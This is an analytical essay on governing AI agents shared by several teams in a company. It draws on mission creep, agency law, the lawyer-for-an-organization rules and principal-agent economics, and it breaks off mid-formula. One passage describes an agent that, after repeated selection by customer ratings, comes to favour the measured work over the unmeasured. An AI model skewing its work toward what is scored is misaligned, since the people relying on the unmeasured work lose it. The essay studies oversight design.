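Arif Kornweitz objects to the idea of mission creep in an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In one of the essay's examples, an employer has a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and later uses it to track attendance. Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to serve many functions, so a change of function is normal for these systems and not a technical exception. The objection is even stronger for AI agents, because a language model has no single proper use. A company therefore has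 to decide what its agent is for and write that down, ideally in a charter.

### When a changed mission is a success

The US polio foundation, now called the March of Dimes, changed its mission and did well. It began in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis and paid for much of the research behind the Salk vaccine. When the vaccine proved effective in 1955, the foundation had largely achieved its purpose, and in 1958 its leaders turned it towards birth defects. The sociologist David Sills, who studied the foundation's volunteers in the 1950s, called such changes a "succession of goals". Closing the foundation would have kept it true to its original mission, but a national network of volunteers and donors would have been lost.

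We therefore can't tell adaptation from creep by how far the new mission is from the old one. A better test is whether someone with authority over the whole organization explicitly decided on the new role and provided the resources it required. The cases compare as follows.

| Case | Explicit decision on the new role? | Made by a body with authority over the whole? | Resources to match? |
|---|---|---|---|
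| Polio foundation turns to birth defects | Yes | Yes, its leaders | Yes, it kept its fundraising network |
| Broader UN mandate in Somalia | Yes | Yes, the Security Council | No, the force was short of staff |
| UNHCR expands beyond Europe | Yes, though staff often prepared the way | Yes, the General Assembly | Largely, as its budget grew |
| UNHCR relaxes its rule on returns | No, exceptions accumulated | No | Not considered |
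| Social Security number becomes a general ID | Only on separate uses | No single body approved the overall result | Some legal limits, from 1974 |
| Invented agent by month 10 | Only on separate additions | No | No, nobody had the job of reviewing the whole |

When a new role passes the test, someone has considered the choice and can be asked to defend it. The choice may still be a bad one, even if people with full authority made it openly.

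The test can also become a formality. When the General Assembly let UNHCR choose which groups to help, it authorised later expansions before anyone knew what they would be. An administrator who tells an agent to "take on related tasks as needed" does much the same. Every later task then counts as approved, so the test can't detect drift. To avoid this, whoever approves an expansion has to describe the resulting role, including what stays outside it.

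For an agent, the resources in question are mostly people's time. Computing power is easy to buy, but someone has to check the agent's work, handle complaints and update its instructions. If a company approves five roles and assigns one person to supervise them for an hour a week, it repeats the mistake in Somalia on a small scale.

### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

Sponsors can add tasks to an agent far more easily than to a public body. Before the World Bank could enter a new field, governments had to agree on it, find money and wait for the Bank to hire people. Agencies put off adopting the Social Security number for years because they would have had to change their records. A team can add a standing instruction to a shared agent in one chat message, without such delays. The Bank's shareholders can also reconsider its whole agenda together through its board, whereas teams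 usually instruct an agent separately and may never see one another's requests.

Staff in public bodies sometimes resist mission creep. Lindt's advisers argued against helping the Algerians, and although they lost, Lindt had to answer them. An agent doesn't work late or lose colleagues to exhaustion, so its workload gives it no comparable reason to protest, and its managers don't see resignations. A developer could instruct it to question requests outside its role, but this works only if someone has defined the role. Overload is therefore likely to appear as worse answers for some of the teams, who may not know that tasks added by another team are the cause.

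The idea that staff expand their own remit is much less convincing for an agent, which has no salary or career that depends on growth. Role drift, as described earlier, can also happen without the agent wanting a larger budget. But Barnett and Finnemore's alternative explanation still applies, because an agent also has to interpret vague instructions. If support tells it to "help customers", the agent has to work out whether that includes offering a refund. An agent that proposes its own tasks can widen its role further. Some people around the agent may also gain from its growth. The team that built it might enjoy being responsible for something the whole company uses, much as Lindt valued his agency's standing.

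Goal displacement has similar effects in AI agents and in officials, but probably a different cause. Officials can become attached to procedures they know well and that their careers reward, whereas an agent applies an old instruction simply because the text is still in its input. The agent's problem is easier to fix, since deleting a sentence takes less effort than changing a profession's habits. However, someone has to notice that the instruction no longer serves its purpose, and the agent may follow it so reliably that nobody has a reason to check.

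Exceptions may become normal faster for an AI agent than for a human organization. Suppose the support team lets the example agent send replies without review during a busy weekend, and the agent saves this as the channel's practice. The exception would be a standing instruction by Monday, while a comparable change at UNHCR took years.

Better records are the agent's clearest advantage. Barnett and Finnemore report a criticism that the UN arranged its conferences on the lessons of Somalia so that nothing embarrassing could come out. They also describe the World Bank as having little interest in evaluating its own projects. Software can log every instruction, edit and tool call, and it has no reputation to protect. A company could use such a log to reconstruct how its agent came to hold customer records and supply figures for staff reviews. But complete records do not prevent creep. The main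 steps in the spread of the Social Security number were public, including a presidential order, and the number still became something nobody had set out to create. A log also shows that support added an instruction in month 10, but not whether anyone considered how it would interact with the others.

An agent's expanded role should also be easier to reverse. Staff, borrowers and outside supporters all had reasons to keep the World Bank's programmes going, while a company can split an agent in two without dismissing anyone. But the teams that rely on the agent also have reasons to resist change, and the sales team may defend the agent's link to the customer database as firmly as any supporter defended a World Bank programme.

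## Who is the principal?

To tell whether someone with enough authority approved an agent's new role, an organization must know whose authority counts. A shared agent's principal could be the person making the request, the team that configured the agent for that use, the agent's owner or administrator, or the organization itself. The organization is the best answer, but only if it has named who speaks for it and on which subjects.

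A personal assistant acts for the person who gives it instructions, but an agent in a company may take instructions from one party and act for another. When a support worker asks the agent in the invented example to draft a reply, the agent follows the worker's instruction but writes on behalf of the company.

### Four answers

The simplest answer is that the principal is the person who typed the request. That person knows what the task is for and can correct the result. This answer also fits how developers build language models. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training data normally has a single user role, so a model has no built-in way to represent several users with different rights. Treating the requester as the principal works well in direct messages with Claude Tag, where Claude uses the requester's own accounts.

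Anthropic says that Claude doesn't act on behalf of any single user in a shared channel. If it did, it could help personnel count an engineer's closed tickets and then help the engineer inflate the count. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call "help whoever you are talking to" the wrong objective for an agent that deals with other people on its principal's behalf. In one of their examples, an agent is selling a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000. If a buyer asked for the lowest acceptable price, an agent that simply helped the buyer would reveal that figure. Colleagues are rarely as opposed as buyer and seller, but the paper's examples also include an agent that mediates between two employees.

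The team that configured a use of the agent has usually thought about it beyond a single request. Support knows what a good reply to a customer looks like, and its standing instructions still apply when the agent runs at night without a request. But if support is the principal for replies to customers, legal has no authority over them, and legal's ban on discussing unreleased features is probably the instruction the company least wants the agent to ignore. If legal counts as having configured part of the use, the agent has two principals with opposite instructions about the same email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users among the sources of instructions, but this list doesn't distinguish between the two teams if both are users.

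An owner or administrator is easier to identify. This person can see the whole configuration, withdraw permissions and answer for the agent when something goes wrong. If the five teams in the example disagreed, an owner could at least end the dispute. But controlling a system doesn't give someone authority over the work people do with it. An IT administrator who can connect the customer database shouldn't decide what the company promises its customers or how it judges its engineers.

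The remaining candidate is the organization. The company pays for the agent, its name is on the replies, and it usually bears the consequences when one is wrong. If the company is the principal, then conflicting instructions from sales and legal are inconsistent instructions from a single principal, and the company can settle which it means. But it can do so only through people. Westbrook (2024), in *From Fidelity to Precarity*, notes that a corporation can traditionally sign a contract only through a human agent, and the same is true when it instructs an AI agent. Naming the company as the principal may therefore just replace the question of who the principal is with the question of who speaks for it. An agent told to serve the company, and not the people it deals with, could also treat the company's interest as a reason to overrule any of them.

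### How agency law handles authority

Lawyers have long worked on both difficulties, because human agents often take orders from several people in one organization. The main American summary of agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which courts widely follow. It defines agency as a relationship in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

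An agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done, based on what the principal has expressed to the agent. Suppose a human support worker has the conflicting instructions from support and legal in the invented example, and a customer asks for a feature's release date. The worker can't reasonably believe that the company wants to disclose the date, because the company has also said, through legal, that it doesn't. The worker still has authority to answer the rest of the customer's email. Since authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when acting, permission from month 4 doesn't settle what the company wants in month 10.

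*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. An agent has it when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for the principal. If the worker promises the customer the feature by March, the company may have to stand by the promise despite legal's ban, because the customer saw a company email address and a job title but had no way of seeing the ban. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) explains that an agent can't create apparent authority through its own conduct alone. The exception is when the principal makes the agent its only point of contact, as a company might do with a support agent.

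The employees who instruct a shared AI agent are legally agents of the company, and the AI agent has to judge whether each of them is entitled to give a particular instruction. By analogy with apparent authority, it should rely on what the company has shown it, such as a charter or an administrator's settings, and not on what people say about themselves, so a message reading "personnel has cleared me to see these figures" gives its sender no authority.

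The law also lets two or more people, called *coprincipals*, appoint one agent for the same matter, for example when two sisters ask one broker to sell a house they have inherited. If an agent's principals are dealing with each other, such as a buyer and a seller, the American Law Institute's rules also require the agent to treat each fairly and in good faith, tell each that it also acts for the other, and disclose facts that would reasonably affect each principal's judgement, unless that principal already knows them or doesn't want to.

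Teams in one company aren't normally separate legal persons, so they aren't coprincipals. A closer match is the rule that an agent must obey lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". This lets one principal speak through as many people as it designates. If the company in the example never decided who speaks for it on staff reviews, that is the company's omission, and the agent can't fix it by guessing. The duty to disclose is still worth borrowing, because engineers and personnel have partly opposed interests in the ticket figures, and each should know that the agent also works for the other.

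### What a company's lawyer does

A company's lawyer is in a position similar to a shared agent's. Sales, personnel and the chief executive may all ask the lawyer for help, and their interests sometimes conflict. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt, often with changes. Under its *Rule 1.13* (2023), the lawyer represents the organization "acting through its duly authorized constituents", such as its directors, officers and employees. The lawyer takes instructions from these people, but the client is the organization.

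The difference matters most when their interests differ from the company's. The lawyer then has to explain who the client is. According to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, interviewing an employee in an internal investigation doesn't make that employee a client either, and the lawyer may tell the employee only what the organization has authorized.

A lawyer for an organization must ordinarily accept the decisions that constituents make for it, even decisions of doubtful wisdom, according to the comments on *Rule 1.13* (2024) of the Maine Rules of Professional Conduct. The American Bar Association's rule requires the lawyer to step in only when the lawyer knows that someone in the organization is violating a legal duty to it, or breaking the law in a way that others could attribute to it, or intends to do either. The conduct must also be likely to cause the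 organization substantial injury.

The lawyer must then do what the organization's best interest reasonably requires. Usually this means referring the matter to a higher authority and, if it is serious enough, to the highest authority, ordinarily the board of directors. If even the highest authority insists on a clear violation of law or fails to deal with it in time, the lawyer may reveal information outside the organization. The lawyer may do this only if they reasonably believe that substantial injury is reasonably certain, and only as far as necessary to prevent it.

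These rules address the worry that an agent serving the company could overrule everyone in it. The lawyer's main remedy is to take a serious matter to someone with more authority, and an AI agent could do the same. It would carry out ordinary instructions, including ones that seem unwise, and refer serious conflicts to a person. But disclosure outside the organization is poorly suited to an agent. A lawyer has professional training, can question the people involved and may face discipline for a wrongful disclosure. An agent that sees only a few channels may not be able to tell whether an incriminating message is real, a joke or a forgery. A company could sensibly require the agent to take matters no further than a named person inside the company, with a second person named in case the first is involved.

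### A program is not an agent in law

All of this law concerns people and organizations. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The legal definition also requires the agent to consent, and it is unclear what consent by a program would mean. So a shared agent owes its company no legal duty of loyalty.

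Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that courts shouldn't apply agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to do both. The law keeps human agents within their authority through duties and penalties, while a company can keep software within its authority by controlling the software's interfaces with other systems. An AI agent with no connection to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever anyone tells it. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no counterpart to the legal duties about loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include these duties in model training.

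Kolt (2026) likewise uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including discretion, loyalty and unequal information, but is more doubtful about the usual remedies. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with systems that act very fast, on a very large scale, and make decisions that people can't interpret. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's loyalty alone, but it is a weaker objection to borrowing the law's way of assigning authority, because a company can write down who may instruct the agent, when an instruction ends and where conflicts should be referred without giving the agent any legal status.

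Agency law still applies to the people around the agent. A sales manager who tells the agent to promise a feature is acting for the company, just as if the manager had asked a colleague. The agent's lack of legal status doesn't free the company from responsibility. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer.

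### Testing the answers on the invented example

Personnel's request in month 9 is awkward because the engineers it concerns also use the agent. If the principal is whoever makes the request, the agent serves personnel and the engineers in turn. If it is the team that configures the agent, personnel and engineering are both principals for the same ticket data. If it is the agent's owner, an engineering manager could block the request or make the figures look better before a review of their own department.

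If the organization is the principal, personnel can speak for it on staff reviews and engineering can speak for it on bug summaries, so an engineer can't order the agent to hide a low ticket count from a review. But somebody must have authorised personnel to use ticket data for reviews. The agent's existing access to the tickets isn't enough. The company also has to tell engineers that the agent reports on their work, much as a company's lawyer explains to employees who the client is. Otherwise, an engineer who thinks of the agent as engineering's own tool might tell it that a slow month was due to illness.

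Who counts as the principal also affects what happens to an instruction when the person who gave it leaves. Suppose the sales manager who asked the agent to mention upcoming features leaves in month 5. If the manager was the principal, the instruction should lapse, but by the same rule legal's ban would lapse when the lawyer who wrote it resigned. If the sales team is the principal, the instruction stays until sales withdraws it, even if nobody there remembers it. An owner could delete it but might not know who still depends on it.

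If the organization is the principal, the sales instruction was always the company's and survives the manager's departure. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an individual principal's death ends an agent's authority once the agent has notice of it, but an employee who leaves was never the principal. Authority also ends when the principal revokes it, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Legal's ban in month 7 is such a change, and without it the sales instruction would still stand. A company that wants instructions to expire after their sponsor leaves therefore has to make that rule itself, for example by requiring a new sponsor within a month.

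A human agent's apparent authority lasts until outsiders no longer have reason to believe in it. Similarly, customers who have heard about upcoming features from an AI agent for months may keep relying on what it told them after the company has changed the agent's instructions.

A team can also pursue a goal that harms the company. Suppose support's bonuses depend on customer ratings, and the team tells the agent to offer a refund to anyone who complains. If the requester or the team is the principal, the agent complies. If the owner is the principal, the outcome depends on whether the owner notices. If the organization is the principal, then under the lawyer's rule a lawful decision stands even if it loses the company money, as long as support is entitled to decide on refunds. The agent can mention the cost and carry on.

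The answer changes if the refunds exceed support's budget, because support has then exceeded its authority and the agent should ask whoever controls the money. If support told the agent to conceal a security fault that the law required the company to report, the agent should stop and refer the matter to someone more senior. A company can ask its agent to refer matters sooner than a lawyer would, because asking takes only one message, but a manager who gets forty such questions a day will probably stop reading them.

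### Authority by subject

Suppose a vice-president of marketing joins support's channel and tells the agent to give an important customer the release date of a new feature. If the requester is the principal, the agent obeys. If support is the principal, the agent refuses, but it would also refuse the same request from the chief executive. If an administrator is the principal, the administrator could decide, but has no special knowledge of what the company can safely promise. If the organization is the principal, the answer depends on whether it has authorised this vice-president to speak for it about unreleased features, which a job title doesn't show.

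Companies divide authority by subject for reasons that have little to do with rank. A junior lawyer may understand a liability better than the vice-president, and has the job of answering for it. The person who wants a result is often the wrong person to approve an exception, so a finance director shouldn't approve their own expenses. Being senior in one department is also not a reason to read another department's personnel files. Rank does help when two teams in a dispute share a manager who can settle it, but that manager's authority comes from being responsible for both teams' work.

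Yang and colleagues use both ways of assigning authority in Muses-Bench, their set of tests for agents that serve several users. In one test, each simulated user has an authority level from 1 to 10, and the higher level wins a conflict, so a chief executive who wants to halt work on a new model prevails over an engineer who wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. In another, the agent guards confidential information such as a salary database, and each resource has a list of users who may see it. The personnel director can ask for total salary spending, but an engineer who asks about pay cuts gets nothing confidential.

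The researchers call their fixed ranking "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They write that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, based on ownership, delegation and consent. They warn that encoding seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power. A model's score on the ranking test thus measures how well it follows a ranking, not whether a company should use one.

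For the invented company, a division by subject might look like this.

| Subject | Who speaks for the company | Whose request isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| What a bug summary contains | Engineering | Personnel, although it uses the ticket data |
| Ordinary replies to customers | Support | Sales, although it knows the customers |
| Statements about unreleased features | Legal | A senior manager in marketing or sales |
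| Use of ticket figures in staff reviews | Personnel, within employment law and company policy | An engineering manager who wants to compare staff |
| Connections to databases | The administrator, with the agreement of the team responsible for the data | The team that wants the connection |

A list like this takes an hour or two to write and would have exposed the conflict between sales and legal in month 7. Subjects overlap, so the list can't settle everything. A customer's question about a security fault in an unreleased feature concerns support, legal and whoever handles security. If all three give the agent different instructions, the company also needs a rule for ranking them.

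### People who are affected but give no instructions

The agent replies to customers, and an engineer's pay may depend on its counts. If the requester were the principal, any customer who wrote to support would be a principal and could order a refund. Under the other three answers, customers have no authority over the agent, and engineers have none when the personnel team is using it for reviews.

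Third parties still have claims on the company. The law can bind a company through apparent authority, and it also makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit against others in the course of their work. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer science has given too little theoretical attention to third parties, who are central to agency law. An agent can be completely loyal to its principal and still harm them. Li and Shi test for this. In one example, someone asks the agent who else saw a workplace incident. An agent that names the witnesses fails, even if it reveals nothing about its own principal.

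Affected people have no power to direct the agent, but their interests limit what its principal may tell it to do. A charter can state those limits, for example by forbidding the agent to deceive customers or to use in a review what an engineer told it in confidence. It should also name a contact for reporting mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions, and an engineer whose ticket count is wrong needs that right even if they have never used the agent.

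The same person can both speak for the company and be affected by how it uses the agent. An engineer speaks for the company when telling the agent how to summarise a bug, but is an affected person when personnel asks for the figures. Using the agent to summarise bugs doesn't mean agreeing to personnel's use of it. A charter is also a weak protection if only the company's managers write it, since they can easily remove its limits. Employment and consumer law set minimum protections that managers can't remove, but these vary by country.

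## What happens when an agent answers to several principals?

A company's teams can instruct an agent together or separately, even if the company is the agent's principal. When they instruct it separately, economic theory predicts that they will oversee it too little and that it will neglect work nobody measures. The oversight prediction applies to AI agents almost unchanged, because it depends on how the teams behave. Predictions about an agent's effort mostly depend on pay, so they apply to an AI agent only where something else serves the same function as pay.

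Parties who share an agent form a *collective principal* if they settle their differences first and give the agent one joint instruction, and are *multiple principals* if each instructs it separately. The distinction comes from political science, where *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) compared different models of the principal in development aid.

In month 0 of the invented example, the engineers may have disagreed about what a bug summary should contain, but they gave the agent one instruction, so they were a collective principal. From month 2, each new team added its own requests without a joint decision, which made the teams multiple principals. If sales and legal had met before giving their opposite instructions, they might have agreed on a single rule that let the agent mention a feature once the company had announced it.

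Parties can disagree strongly and still act as a collective principal. A large company's shareholders often want different things, but its procedures produce a single decision on managers' pay. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) therefore treats the shareholders as one principal. It contrasts this with a brand manager who reports to both a marketing and a finance vice-president, each with some control over the manager's pay.

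### Why separate principals weaken incentives

Bernheim and Whinston's model covers principals who don't coordinate. Each principal announces what it will pay the agent for every possible result. The agent adds up the offers and chooses an action. The principals can see only the result, which also depends on luck.

Because the agent cares only about the total offered, any principal can cancel out the others' offers and add its own. In equilibrium, no principal would gain by changing its offer. The combined offers then induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but it is often the wrong action. With five principals, each weighs only a fifth of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of encouraging it, so the agent usually works less than the principals would jointly want.

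The lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) work through a simple case. Each principal cares about one task, and the agent's result in each task is its effort plus some luck. If the principals agree on one pay scheme, the best bonus is

*s* = *p* / (1 + *αvk*)

If *n* principals set their schemes separately, the bonuses for a task add up to

*s* = *p* / (1 + *nαvk*)

Here *s* is the agent's total bonus for one more unit of a result, and *p* is what that unit is worth to the principal who wants it. *α* is the agent's dislike of risk, *v* is the variance of the luck, and *k* measures how quickly effort becomes more unpleasant as the agent does more of it. The agent's effort on the task is *s*/*k*, so halving the bonus halves the effort.

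Suppose a unit is worth $100 and *αvk* equals 1. Principals who act together would pay a bonus of $50. Two who act separately would pay $33 in total, and five would pay about $17.

With two principals, the one who wants the task offers $67, which is more than the joint bonus. The other deducts $33 for each unit because the agent will accept a lower fixed salary if it does less of someone else's work, and the principal who made the deduction keeps the difference. If neither principal could base pay on the other's results, the bonus would return to $50.

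The economist Avinash Dixit used this kind of model to explain why public bodies, which often answer to several principals, offer weaker incentives than private firms. *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) is also about this comparison.

The loss disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk, because *α* is then zero and both formulas give the full $100. Bernheim and Whinston show that separate principals can also do as well as united ones if the agent doesn't care which action it takes, or if it already prefers the action that would be best for them jointly. In this model, the loss therefore requires both conflict between principals and an agent whose pay has to encourage effort and compensate for risk at the same time.

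### Effort moves to what is measured

Even a single principal can distort an agent's work by rewarding only part of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers paid according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for scores may make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to spend less time on what the tests leave out.

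Their model shows how large the bonus should be. If the tests measure basic skills perfectly, and teachers do some of the untested work without extra pay, the formula reduces to

*b* = *B*₁ − *dB*₂

For each additional unit of tested teaching, the teacher receives a bonus of *b* and gives up *d* units of untested teaching. *B*₁ is the value of that unit of tested teaching, and *B*₂ is the value of a unit of untested teaching.

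If a unit of tested teaching is worth $100 and a unit of untested teaching is worth $150, the best bonus is $25 when *d* is one half. When *d* is 1, the formula gives minus $50, which would penalise good scores. That would be pointless if teachers could lower the scores without effort, so the school should pay a fixed wage. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, *d* is negative and the bonus should be higher than $100.

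Homeowners hate delays, but home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to suggest that commercial buyers can offer this bonus because they can specify and check the quality of the work. A homeowner who paid for speed might get a builder who finished on time but ignored the details.

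In the invented example, the engineers are in the same position as the teachers once closed tickets count in their performance reviews. The ticket count doesn't include writing a clear bug report or helping a colleague.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide work between two people. In their model, each task should be one person's responsibility, with the easily measured tasks going to one person and the rest to the other. The employer can then pay bonuses for the measured work without drawing effort away from the unmeasured work. But Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, finds that sharing poorly measured tasks among several people is sometimes better, so the model doesn't justify a general rule against shared responsibility.

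### Oversight that no team will pay for

Suppose someone could review all the example agent's instructions in 10 hours, and that removing conflicts and outdated rules would save each of the five teams 5 hours. No team would do the review alone, because it would spend 10 hours to save 5, even though the teams would save 25 hours between them.

The outcome depends on how the cost compares with what one team gains and with what they all gain:

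| Cost of the review | Net result for a team that does it alone | Net result for all five teams | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Gains 1 hour | Gain 21 hours | One team has reason to do it |
| 10 hours | Loses 5 hours | Gain 15 hours | Nobody does it, although it is worthwhile |
| 30 hours | Loses 25 hours | Lose 5 hours | Nobody does it, and nobody should |

Principals who share oversight of an agent can face a free-rider problem, in which each leaves the job to the others. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) analyses this problem for two legislative committees that oversee one government agency. Only the agency knows how much of a project's cost it could have avoided. Either committee can pay for an audit, but both learn the results. If an audit costs more than either committee would gain from it, but less than their combined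 gain, neither orders it.

Both committees in the model want a cheaper project, and the audit goes undone only because there are two of them. Likewise, in the invented example, agreeing about unreleased features would not give sales or legal a reason to spend 10 hours on a review.

Making reviews more effective can make the problem worse. Suppose a review still takes one team 10 hours, but a better method saves each of the five teams 8 hours instead of 5. No team does the review, because it would still spend more time than it saves for itself, and together the teams now miss out on a net 30 hours instead of 15.

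Gailmard also finds cases in which better audits leave the principals worse off. Suppose only two teams use an agent with a fault, and finding it would save each team 40 hours. A review takes 9 hours and has a 60% chance of finding the fault. If one team does a review, a second by the other team raises the chance to 84%. That increase is worth 9.6 hours to the second team, so it goes ahead. Together, the teams can expect to gain about 49 hours after subtracting the time spent on both reviews.

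If a better tool raises each review's chance of success to 70%, a second review adds only 21 percentage points, worth 8.4 hours, so the other team leaves the job to its colleagues. The teams therefore use the tool less after it improves, and with only one review, the expected joint gain falls to 47 hours.

Some reviewers also gain a benefit they don't have to share. A politician who exposes waste gets news coverage, and a manager who fixes a company's agent might get credit for it. In the five-team example, credit worth more than 5 hours of a team's time would make the 10-hour review worthwhile. This incentive works only if the company notices such work, and reviewers may then concentrate on faults that make an impressive report.

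Gailmard suggests that legislators could trade favours, cooperate over the long term or let party leaders enforce a bargain. A company has an easier solution, since its teams have a common boss. The boss can assign the review to one person and split the time among the teams at 2 hours each, which leaves every team 3 hours better off. Shortening the review also works. If software did most of the comparison and cut the review to 4 hours, a single team would have reason to take it on alone.

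### Evidence from human organizations

Much of the evidence on measurement comes from private firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on makers of electronic components, which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure one person's sales. A competing theory emphasised specific training, but that didn't predict the choice. The result fits the idea that a fixed wage protects work such as building customer loyalty, although the study relied on managers' perceptions and didn't test this idea directly.

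Fast-food chains show a similar pattern. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, so they kept most of what an extra sale brought in. Managers of company-owned restaurants did much the same job but typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees can have strong incentives to sell because they also own the restaurant's long-term value, while a manager with the same incentives might let the restaurant run down.

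These comparisons support the multitask model better than they support the claim that having several principals weakens incentives. Public bodies tend to offer weaker financial incentives, but their work is also harder to measure, so it is difficult to tell whether the measurement problem or the number of principals matters more.

In 2009, the legal scholar Eric Biber argued that US government agencies with several goals tend to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of their main work. His argument rests on economic theory and case histories, so it is better evidence of how neglect happens than of how often. One remedy is to put a second agency in charge of the neglected goal and let it comment on the main agency's plans or veto them. In the invented company, legal could play that part by checking replies about unreleased features instead of relying on support to remember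 the ban.

The evidence on free-riding is weaker. Gailmard cites Joel Aberbach's research on the US Congress, which found that committees set up specifically for oversight had less developed information networks than other committees and used them less effectively. The model predicts a similar pattern, because more of the benefit of a committee's work goes to other committees when oversight is most of what it does. Gailmard calls the evidence only suggestive, and committees differ in many other ways.

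Psychologists have studied how workers are affected by answering to several people. For *Organizational Stress* (1964), Robert Kahn and colleagues combined a national survey with interviews at industrial firms. They distinguished *role conflict*, in which people make incompatible demands on a worker, from *role ambiguity*, in which the worker doesn't know what the job requires. Workers under strong role conflict reported more tension and less satisfaction, and tended to withdraw from the people making the demands.

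In 1970 John Rizzo, Robert House and Sidney Lirtzman wrote a questionnaire to measure role conflict and role ambiguity. It asked, for instance, whether respondents received incompatible requests from two or more people. Answers about conflict and answers about ambiguity formed separate groups, which suggests that a job can have one problem without the other. Many later studies used the questionnaire. In 2000 a meta-analysis of job performance by Travis Tubre and Judith Collins found that role ambiguity was associated with somewhat lower performance, while role conflict had almost no relationship with it.

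Conflicting instructions may still do harm that these studies miss. Workers can ask their bosses to resolve a contradiction, or quietly decide which boss matters more, and the boss they chose may be the one who rates their performance. The studies are also mostly correlational, so poor performance could itself leave people less sure of what their bosses want. Still, the studies give a company a reason to look beyond open contradictions, like the one between sales and legal, and clarify vague instructions such as "help customers".

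### What carries over to AI agents

A language model receives no salary and can't lose income through bad luck, so the bonus formulas don't describe how it responds to an instruction. Some proposed remedies don't apply to AI agents for the same reason. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a monitoring scheme that would lead separate principals to coordinate, but only if the agent's aversion to risk falls fast enough as it gets richer, a condition that has no equivalent for a workplace AI agent.

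In Bernheim and Whinston's model, a principal who wants more of the agent's effort has to pay for it. By contrast, a team that writes "this is urgent" in a chat channel pays nothing, and it has a reason to exaggerate its priorities if other teams do. The agent therefore can't tell from the instructions alone how much each team would give up to get what it asks for.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes a similar shift in thinking about human workers, from models focused narrowly on pay to models in which firms use non-financial instruments extensively. A company has only non-financial instruments for managing an AI agent. It can change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions, or choose a different model.

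Training or selecting an agent by its scores does act somewhat like pay. Suppose the company tries two versions of the example agent's instructions and keeps the one whose replies customers rate more highly. If nobody rates the bug summaries, the company could choose a version that pleases customers but writes worse summaries. After several rounds, the agent would favor the measured work, much like the teachers, without wanting a high rating. As with the teachers, the remedy is to measure the summaries as well or give customer ratings less weight when choosing a version.

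A limited computing budget also makes tasks compete for the agent's time, as they do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. If the company pays for a fixed amount of processing each month, a long report for personnel leaves less for support's replies. Each team also has a reason to ask for more than it needs, because the extra comes mostly out of the other teams' share. If the company raises the limit whenever the agent is busy, this problem mostly disappears, but the company pays more.

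Teams that share an agent can cancel one another's standing instructions, much as principals in economic theory cancel one another's offers. Support's rule about answering in full can undo legal's ban even if nobody in support has read the ban. Economic theory assumes that principals do this knowingly and at a cost, but a team can do it by accident.

Keeping each team's notes in its own channel would stop one team from overwriting another's rules, much as principals in the lecture notes' model stop weakening each other's incentives when they can't tie pay to each other's results. But separate channels would also make conflicts harder to find, since legal couldn't see that sales had told the agent to discuss upcoming features.

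Free-riding on oversight also applies to AI agents. The calculation about the 10-hour review holds whatever the agent wants and however it learns, as long as the team that does the review puts in all the hours and shares the benefit. Adding more teams makes the review more valuable overall but gives no team more reason to do it, so a popular agent could end up with less oversight than it had when engineering was its only user.

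Bernheim and Whinston propose putting an intermediary between the principals and the agent. The principals make their offers to the intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. In their model, this achieves the same result as full cooperation if the principals can't go around the intermediary. For a shared agent, the owner could be the intermediary, collecting the teams' requests, working with them to settle conflicts and writing the standing instructions, so that the teams again act as a collective principal.

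The arrangement fails if anyone in a channel can still save a rule by typing "remember". But if only the owner can save rules, a team that wants its reports as tables has to wait for the owner. A company could let teams save rules about the format of their own results and send any rule that affects customers, staff or another team's work through the owner.

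## Can the teams' goals be combined into one consistent mandate?

An owner who collects the teams' requests still has to combine them into one mandate. One proposal is to score each action by how well it serves each team and have the agent choose the action with the highest weighted total. This makes the agent's choices consistent, but somebody has to set the scores and weights, and every team has a reason to exaggerate. Voting on one instruction at a time avoids scores but can give the agent contradictory instructions. A company will probably do better to set firm limits first, have the teams discuss serious conflicts, and use weights only for minor trade-offs.

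### A weighted sum of goals

Suppose team *i* gives an action *a* the score *u*ᵢ(*a*), and the company gives that team the weight *w*ᵢ. With *n* teams, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

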